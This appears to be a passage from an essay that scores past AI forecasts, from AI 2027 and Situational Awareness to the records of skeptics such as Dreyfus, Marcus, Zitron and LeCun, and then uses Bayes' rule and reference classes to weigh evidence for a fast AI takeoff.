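- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had a leading company worth that much in June.
- Time horizons at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of the team's intended curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve it had published.
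- Computing power was mostly on schedule, although probably no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a model released in February 2025.

The total depends on how the graders average these results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so averaging all 15 gives that category almost half the weight. The mean pace is then 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, which lowers their grade to 58–66%. They argued, sensibly, that predictions about computing power alone should not dominate, because the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces.

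The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they had mainly misjudged the starting point. Suppose forecasters believe that AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predict 1.6 times a year later, but the true figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.4. The speed-up grew by 0.3, as they predicted, but measured from their original 1.3 it grew by only 0.1, a third as much.

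That prediction now looks much better. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic in November, which in Greenblatt's model requires software research to be about 2.05 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power explains much of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI labor alone is closer to 1.6.

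The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and got a pace of 70–90%. This time it left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had scored badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly scored well. Because of these changes, the new figure does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up relative to the scenario. At a pace of 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

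The forecasters graded their own work. They published their calculations, but chose which predictions to count and when to drop them. An outside reader who tracks 53 of the scenario's predictions found similar results in spring 2026, with 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, and 22 unclear or untestable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of those with a clear result. The reader thought that most predictions about capabilities were running late, while several about security had come true early. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before an AI in the scenario does.

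All these grades cover the period before takeoff. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which things go on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the first do not show that the second will happen.

### Grading *Situational Awareness*

A scorecard published two years after Aschenbrenner's essay assessed eight of the essay's main predictions. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearest success was the prediction of a huge rise in data center spending, which actual spending has exceeded. Effective compute also grew at roughly the predicted rate.

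Aschenbrenner's failed forecast was that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would fall behind as American companies guarded their algorithms. In mid-2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were only about three to six months behind the leading models. This matters for the essay's argument about national security, because protecting a model's secrets achieves less if competitors can match the model within half a year. A defender of the essay could reply that the best models are still proprietary.

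The scorecard's rating of the prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 was generous, since it relied heavily on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, none met the standard for an employee on any task. The forecast that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 is still unresolved.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

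*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what had happened. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers had accused him of falling for company hype. He had also joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions.

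| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
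| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most but still much too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

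Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low test scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. A computer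 checked every step of the proof, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a breakthrough whose date nobody could predict.

Experts on the institute's panel were wrong by less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports their median estimate as a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance each year, so a solution in 2026 was surprising, but they had not ruled it out.

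An older contest compares experts and superforecasters more cleanly, because both groups answered the same questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

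| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that continued existing trends. Neither group underestimated technology in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024.

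People who expected rapid progress did much better on benchmarks. In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's progress, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Their forecasts were also almost exactly right for a test of machine learning research, but too low for cybersecurity (62% against 82%) and computer use (60% against 72.6%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

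Even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But respondents typically expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

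AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing high school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within two months she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. If the work week that Faisal reported in November is a 50% horizon, and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach around 50 hours by the end of the year. Both forecasts would then be off by about a factor of two, the first too low and the second too high.

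Cotra also chose two tasks in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. She scored these forecasts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done: finish a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old | Not done: match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2 |
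| Logistics | Unclear: organize a child's birthday party | Far from done: organize a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | On track: a coherent four-minute film | Possible by December: a festival-quality short film |
| Designing games | Probably done: a simple visual novel | Not done: ten hours of excellent text adventure |
| Mathematics | Done: solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Arguably done: a paper for a top journal |

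Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count supports this less strongly. If her percentages were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had probably done three easier tasks and one harder one, which is only slightly ahead of schedule. Cotra also warns that she picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Few of her other tasks are long, messy projects like the wedding.

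### Company leaders

Todd found that leaders of AI companies were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expect within six months takes six to 18 months. Their most famous predictions have done worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of the 11 predictions it follows. The only one that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. All three settled predictions by company heads had failed, though the ledger collects the most publicized claims, which are unlikely to be typical.

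Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was wrong about the industry as a whole, where AI was still writing less than that at the end of the year. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September 2026, so he was right about where his own company was heading but may have been up to a year or so early.

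Amodei's dates for broader AI capabilities have also slipped. According to a comment on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030*, Amodei said in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away. In early 2025, he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. His forecast date thus moved about a year later in a year and a half. The newer forecast runs through the end of 2027.

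In January 2026 he predicted that AI would do most software engineers' work within six to twelve months, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. Whether that happens in time depends on what counts as the work. Anthropic's engineers now write little of their code by hand, but they still direct and review what Claude writes.

Elon Musk has the weakest record of the three. In late 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and in 2026 he was predicting AGI by the end of that year. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. The ledger lists this as a failure, which seems harsh, since Altman only said it might happen and programmers did start to rely on agents in 2025. But agents for general office work did not catch on.

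### What forecasters underestimated and overestimated

Recent forecasters most often underestimated what AI companies can improve or sell on their own, above all mathematics and revenue. They also underestimated some dangers. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training.

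SWE-bench Verified is an exception, since both *AI 2027* and the survey's respondents forecast higher scores than models achieved. Respondents had assumed that models would quickly get close to the maximum. In Epoch AI's tests, no model had solved 13% of the problems, so those problems may have been harder than the rest.

Forecasters overestimated how quickly the public and governments would react. Respondents to the survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did. Public attention was also the biggest error the AI Futures Project found in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, China merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen, and the leading American company was better protected against theft than Anthropic or OpenAI actually was.

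Predictions that AI would take over whole jobs have also been premature. The other failure in the ledger is computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Most forecasters on the institute's panel avoided this mistake by expecting no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

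## How the skeptics' predictions have scored

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was a determined critic of Herbert Simon's early forecasts. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that researchers had solved some easy problems and were wrong to assume that the same methods would solve hard ones.

Dreyfus accepted that computers could manage rote tasks, such as word-by-word translation, and simple formal problems like tic-tac-toe. He expected much less progress on formal problems too large to search completely, including chess, go and the proof of difficult theorems. He was most doubtful about tasks that depend on context, such as solving riddles, translating ordinary language and recognizing distorted patterns. He thought that people do these using their bodies, needs and sense of the situation, and that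 no set of explicit rules can replace those.

Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day. Researchers wrote the rules by hand, and their programs kept failing when a problem called for common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, had the same problem. Dreyfus deserves credit because the leaders of the field had predicted the opposite.

Later programs did most of what Dreyfus had doubted computers could do. A chess program at MIT beat him in 1967, though he said he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. Computers now translate well, recognize distorted images and prove hard theorems. They succeeded by learning from examples instead of following handwritten rules, which partly supports his criticism of rule-based programs, but they are still digital computers and most have no body. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*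 (1992), Dreyfus found neural networks more promising than rules, yet doubted that they would generalize as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. His criticism of handwritten rules has held up much better than his claims about computers in general.

### Marcus's lists of what language models cannot do

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, made a similar argument about deep learning in 2012, when he called it a ladder that wouldn't reach the moon (Lichtenberg, *'It's almost tragic'*, 2025). He also published lists of simple questions that models got wrong, which makes some of his claims easy to check.

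In January 2020 Gary Marcus listed problems that GPT-2 could not solve, such as saying how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that two years later GPT-3 could solve most of the problems, and Marcus wrote a new list of 15 that it could not. A year after that, GPT-4 could solve most of those. Marcus later put another set of questions to ChatGPT, found mistakes and called AGI an example of "the madness of crowds". He had used the free version, and other models had already overcome the limitations he criticized.

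The first two lists were accurate about the models Marcus tested. His inference that developers needed a different approach did badly, since larger models built in much the same way avoided most of the failures. He drew a narrower conclusion from the second list, that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". A model can answer 15 questions correctly and still be untrustworthy. Developers may also have trained on questions Marcus had published, so new questions of the same kind would be a fairer test. Marcus has objected to stronger readings of his argument. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, he was unhappy that the blogger Scott Alexander described him as thinking that GPT's performance "proves" something about its whole paradigm.

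When Elon Musk suggested in 2022 that AGI might arrive before 2029, Marcus offered to bet against it. According to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, he named five things that AI would not be able to do by then: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude Fable 5.2 has done the last of these for Fermat's Last Theorem, though Marcus's wording requires a system that can do it for arbitrary proofs. Cooking looks like his safest choice, because it needs a capable robot as well as a capable model.

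### Whether deep learning hit a wall

Marcus's best-known claim is the title of a 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he presented the model as confirmation of that claim, telling Lichtenberg that it was "underwhelming" and that OpenAI had basically sold it as AGI. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had "totally screwed up" the release.

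GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected AGI, but it was on trend. Its time horizon was 1.8 times as long as that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That is a doubling time of 4.4 months, almost the same as METR's trend since 2023. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon about 200 times as long as GPT-4's. These figures are mostly for tidy software tasks, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI progress was stalling in 2022.

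Marcus can reply that the progress did not come from deep learning alone. PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus* summarizes a 2026 post in which he describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as the biggest advance since the language model because it adds symbolic techniques (explicit rules and ordinary program code). He had long recommended such hybrids, so he deserves some credit. But a language model, the component he expected to stall, still determines what Claude Code writes and which tools it runs.

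### His predictions for 2024

Marcus made seven predictions for 2024, later gave himself 7 out of 7, and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and judged which version better described what happened. This helps catch predictions so vague that they would have seemed true whatever happened.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's assessment | Score |
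|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | More than 20, from over ten companies | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | False, because reasoning models arrived | 0 |
| Price wars | True enough | 1 |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | Unclear, leaning true | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) | True | 1 |
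| Modest lasting corporate adoption | False, among the fastest adoptions in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Mostly false, given profits like Nvidia's | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that someone could reasonably argue for 4 but that 5 would be a stretch.

Marcus called the critique incredibly uncharitable. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, because nearly everyone had thought it was imminent and he had publicly said it was not. Prediction market odds support him. In January 2024, the market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before January 2025. Habryka answered that reasoning models were a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. Both positions are defensible, because the prediction combines a false general claim with a true specific one. Full credit for the prediction would raise the total to 4.25.

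Marcus also pointed out that only about two models were at GPT-4's level when he predicted there would be 7–10, and that companies trying out AI had not necessarily adopted it. Several other readers agreed with him about adoption.

A weakness of Habryka's method is that the result depends on how the grader words the opposite of a prediction. He contrasted "modest" adoption with adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest ever, which leaves out everything in between. The method also gives easy and hard predictions the same credit. Few people expected anyone to solve hallucinations within a year, whereas the market put the odds of GPT-5 at about three to one. A grader who rewarded surprising predictions would give more credit to the GPT-5 prediction than to the one about hallucinations.

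### Mathematics

Marcus's clearest miss was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told interviewers that AI was under-hyped (Singju Post, 2025). Todd credits Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw that AI would solve open mathematical problems, and notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

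One week before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In August, Schneier had written in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By then, an OpenAI model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, one of several decades-old problems that AI solved autonomously, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

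Skeptics are sometimes wrong because they judge AI by the models they can use, as Marcus did with the free version of ChatGPT. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes how people mocked public models' mediocre results on Olympiad problems in July 2025, then learned a day later that unreleased models had reached the gold-medal standard. A claim about what AI can currently do may therefore be false when someone makes it, even if the tests behind it were fair.

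Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Marcus emphasizes that Alpöge guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus adds that he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

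That prediction was right, and it fits the general pattern that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers. But Schmidt's forecast was about mathematics, so the prediction doesn't justify the "pure fantasy" verdict. AI has also improved rapidly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which shows that the gains aren't limited to checkable work.

### A count of 2,218 claims

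Judging Gary Marcus's overall accuracy requires more than a few famous examples. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts he had published on Substack since May 2022 and to score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong.

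Marcus was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical flaw. In both models' assessments, his claims about security vulnerabilities held up, but his predictions that the AI bubble would burst had not come true by March. Readers who discussed the dataset on frontpage, a site that collects programming news, noted that his accuracy had risen over the years. One critic attributed this to Marcus limiting his detailed criticism to points on which most people agree and keeping his grander predictions too vague to test.

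Nobody checked the scores by hand. Claude's version, which supplied the headline figures, relied on the model's own judgment and came without a table of evidence. ChatGPT's version used AI companies' documentation, which is unlikely to cover their products' failures in detail. The dataset's creator acknowledged in the discussion that having language models score claims about language models is circular, and invited readers to check individual verdicts.

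A simple count also rewards repetition, so someone who writes every week that models make things up will accumulate many correct claims. ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes, so if these cover the whole set, the average theme appears more than 13 times. Another reader on frontpage suggested linking claims into chains and giving less credit to a true claim when it supports a false one. For instance, "models are unreliable" is true, but if Marcus used it to argue that the industry would soon collapse, a forecaster would want to score the prediction of collapse.

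### Marcus on the AI bubble

Marcus (2024) wrote in July of that year that generative AI would "soon flame out". In August 2025 he told Lichtenberg that the market was already off the cliff, and estimated the sector's annual revenue at about $25 billion, far too little to justify the investment. Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had an annualized revenue of $100 billion.

In November 2026, Marcus reviewed his record in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He took credit for predicting price wars, thin technical advantages and unreliable models, and conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He now thinks the bubble is bursting. Over six months, Nvidia's share price had fallen by 29%, Oracle's by 35% and CoreWeave's by 54%.

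A crash would support Marcus's view that investors paid too much, but it would not show that the technology had failed. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, and Marcus thought it would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. That drop would hurt some investors, but it is not what "flame out" suggested in 2024.

Marcus also still doubts that AGI is near. He said at a conference in Dubai that it would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. This prediction contradicts the most aggressive forecasts and will be easy to score if both sides can agree on what counts as AGI. But he thinks even a 5% chance that he is wrong is reason enough to prepare immediately. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*,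 a reply to a journalist, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but would not bet the entire species.

### Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who also runs a public relations firm, makes bolder claims than Marcus. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen. Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favoring correct or incorrect ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread. He found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything".

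Google forecast that its AI model Gemini would have 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should have been fired for it, but Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also implied that the coding company Cursor couldn't find a buyer even at $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion.

In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the companies' results.

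| Company | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

These figures do not rule out a later decline, since a dying company can grow for a while. But Zitron's evidence was poor. For Meta, he cited an outside tracking service that showed a drop in Facebook's monthly users, while most other estimates showed an increase. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet Zitron used to question Anthropic's revenue counted ten days of March twice and treated two months as one. The company's figures made sense with the errors fixed.

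Zitron has been equally wrong about capabilities. In 2024 he wrote that he saw no signs that the architecture behind language models could do significantly more than it already did. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year. The forum user simianwords collected this passage with others, and some of Zitron's defenders replied that benchmark scores rise only linearly, and that when he said AI video would not get "fixed", he meant it would not become a viable business. The second reply turns a claim about technology into one about profits, so a better model cannot refute it.

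Luu left out predictions that nobody could prove false and those that were almost certain to come true. For example, Zitron predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which was almost certain because OpenAI expected to spend more than it earned.

Including such predictions would mislead because easy successes can hide bad misses in the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. The score is the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecaster who is 99% sure of ten things and wrong about all of them scores 0.98, where the worst possible score is 1. If the same forecaster adds 90 near-certainties at 99% and gets them all right, the score falls to 0.10. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25 and look much worse.

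The choice of claims helps explain why Zitron's record looks so much worse than Marcus's. The 2,218 claims counted for Marcus probably included many safe statements, while Luu removed the safest ones from his review of Zitron. Luu expects his review to contain several errors, partly because Zitron's writing is often imprecise. Zitron has since decided that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu finds that Zitron now makes fewer dated predictions and more that cannot fail.

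### Yann LeCun and compounding errors

Yann LeCun helped invent deep learning and long led AI research at Meta, so his skepticism is specific to language models. On a podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object lying on a table. Anyone knows that the object will move if you push the table, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly, so the information was evidently in text, at least indirectly.

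In 2023 LeCun gave a more general argument. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P = (1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models could not be fixed without a major redesign.

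LeCun's mathematics is right, and METR's measurements show that longer tasks do fail more often. But his formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, whereas reasoning models often notice their errors and go back, and coding agents run tests. The error rate, e, can also fall. Under the formula, half of all attempts succeed when the task length is about 0.69 ÷ e, so the 200-fold growth in time horizons since GPT-4 corresponds to a roughly 200-fold fall in the rate of fatal errors. LeCun identified a real obstacle but underestimated how far developers could reduce it.

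LeCun's most testable claim is still open. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use large language models as the central component of an AI system. The leading systems are all still built around them, but the prediction runs until January 2030. He has since left Meta to found a company that develops an alternative, so he now has a business stake in the prediction as well.

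### What skeptics got right

Skeptics' predictions have been most accurate about reliability. Companies still have no general way to prevent hallucinations, and models that solve famous mathematical problems still fail at ordinary office work. Marcus also points to companies that made extravagant claims about AI and later rehired people.

Skeptics have also been right to distrust dates. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus singles out Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million robotaxis within about a year, and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Bolt reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) that Hinton now admits his predictions about jobs were wrong. Everyone who said that a particular deadline for human-level AI would pass without it has been right so far, but the first such prediction to fail will mean that human-level AI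 has arrived.

The effects on GDP and employment have also been small, as even Todd accepts. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) calls the effects on jobs "more modest than some people expected". That October, Marcus (2026) highlighted a study in which it was very difficult to identify measurable financial effects of companies' AI spending.

Skeptics deserve only modest credit for predicting small economic effects by now, because most forecasters did too. The result also doesn't show which skeptics had the right reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects because organizations take a long time to change, while Zitron expects them because he thinks the technology barely improves. Either reason would explain flat economic statistics in 2026, but only the first is compatible with how much models have improved since 2023.

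### Why lists of failed claims mislead

People who expect rapid progress often share lists of things AI now does that skeptics said it could not do. Such lists would look bad for skeptics even if most of their claims were sound. Suppose skeptics name 100 tasks that AI can't do, and each year AI masters a fifth of the ones that remain. After three years it has mastered 49. The list then shows 49 failures and no successes, because the claim "AI can't do this" can be refuted at any time but never conclusively confirmed. If the skeptics had instead said "not within a year", 80 of their 100 claims would have come true.

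The choice of tasks makes the skeptics' record look even worse. Pointing out that a chatbot can't run a hospital attracts little attention, so skeptics tend to pick simple tasks that current models surprisingly fail. The next model can often do them. The people who compile lists of failed predictions then choose the most embarrassing examples and have no reason to check the claims that still hold.

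The Reddit list that prompted Luu's review shows how selection can make a record look bad. It came from a forum for people who want AI to progress faster, and it included high-profile failures. Zitron's prediction about OpenAI was also listed as a failure, although he had allowed for the company raising more money, which it did. But Luu checked Zitron's predictions that were left off the list and found them just as wrong, so selection did not create his bad record.

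## What past errors on either side say about the next forecast

Many skeptics were wrong about what AI could do. Their errors are weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than they seem, because most of these skeptics would have been wrong even if no takeoff were coming. Yet people who expect a fast takeoff often infer from these errors that skeptics will be wrong about that too.

### From failed predictions to takeoff

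Suppose that a few years ago someone gave a 30% chance that AI would hit a wall, a 50% chance that it would progress rapidly without an explosion, and a 20% chance that it would go through a fast takeoff. Models then passed benchmarks well ahead of expectations. Say the chance of that was 10% if AI was heading for a wall, 60% if it was progressing rapidly, and 90% if a takeoff was on the way.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability (the prior) by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then scales the products so that they add up to 100%.

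| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the evidence | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 6% |
| Rapid progress, no explosion | 50% | 60% | 0.30 | 59% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 35% |

The probability that AI progress will hit a wall is now close to zero, and the probability of a fast takeoff has risen from 20% to 35%. But rapid progress without an intelligence explosion is still the most likely outcome, because AI systems would probably have beaten benchmarks earlier than expected in that case too.

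All of these inputs are illustrative. The next table changes them one or two at a time.

| Change to the example | Wall | Rapid progress | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence 90% likely under rapid progress | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Evidence 30% likely under rapid progress | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| Priors of 65% for rapid progress and 5% for takeoff | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Priors of 30% for rapid progress and 40% for takeoff | 5% | 32% | 63% |

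The probability of a wall stays below 10% in every row, while that of takeoff ranges from 10% to 63%. With the original priors, takeoff becomes more likely than rapid progress only if the evidence was more than 2.5 times as likely under takeoff. Benchmark scores seem unlikely to favor takeoff that strongly, because takeoff is supposed to start after AI automates research, and AI beat these benchmarks before that.

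METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is more relevant. If that finding was twice as likely under takeoff as under rapid progress, the odds would become 6 to 5 in favor of takeoff. But a feedback loop that gives one boost and then fades could also double the pace, so the right factor may be much closer to 1 than to 2.

Williams points out that each of the fast-takeoff camp's main claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Early success on benchmarks mostly supports the view about where AI is heading.

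The reason a skeptic was wrong also matters. Luu notes that someone can have a terrible record despite reasonable arguments, or a perfect one through luck. Yann LeCun's argument about compounding errors failed because models learned to correct their mistakes. His error is almost no evidence for or against the argument that experiments need scarce chips, which doesn't depend on whether models can correct themselves.

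### Sixty years without a takeoff

The opposite inference is that the latest promise of an intelligence explosion is probably empty, because people have promised one since I. J. Good's 1965 paper and it has never come. This record counts against Good's date, since he thought a machine capable of starting one would more likely than not exist by 2000. It counts much less against his argument that an explosion follows once machines can design better machines. No machine could do that in 1985, so the lack of an explosion that year is what one would expect from his argument. The real test of his argument would come if AI fully automated research. Several years of ordinary progress after that would be strong evidence against a fast takeoff.

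The failed dates are still a reason to doubt confident new ones, but how much doubt they justify depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster chooses for comparison. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this choice matters. Under the rule, the chance of success after n straight failures is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year from 1965 to 2025 counts as a trial, there have been 61 failures, and the chance of a takeoff in the next year is 1.6%.

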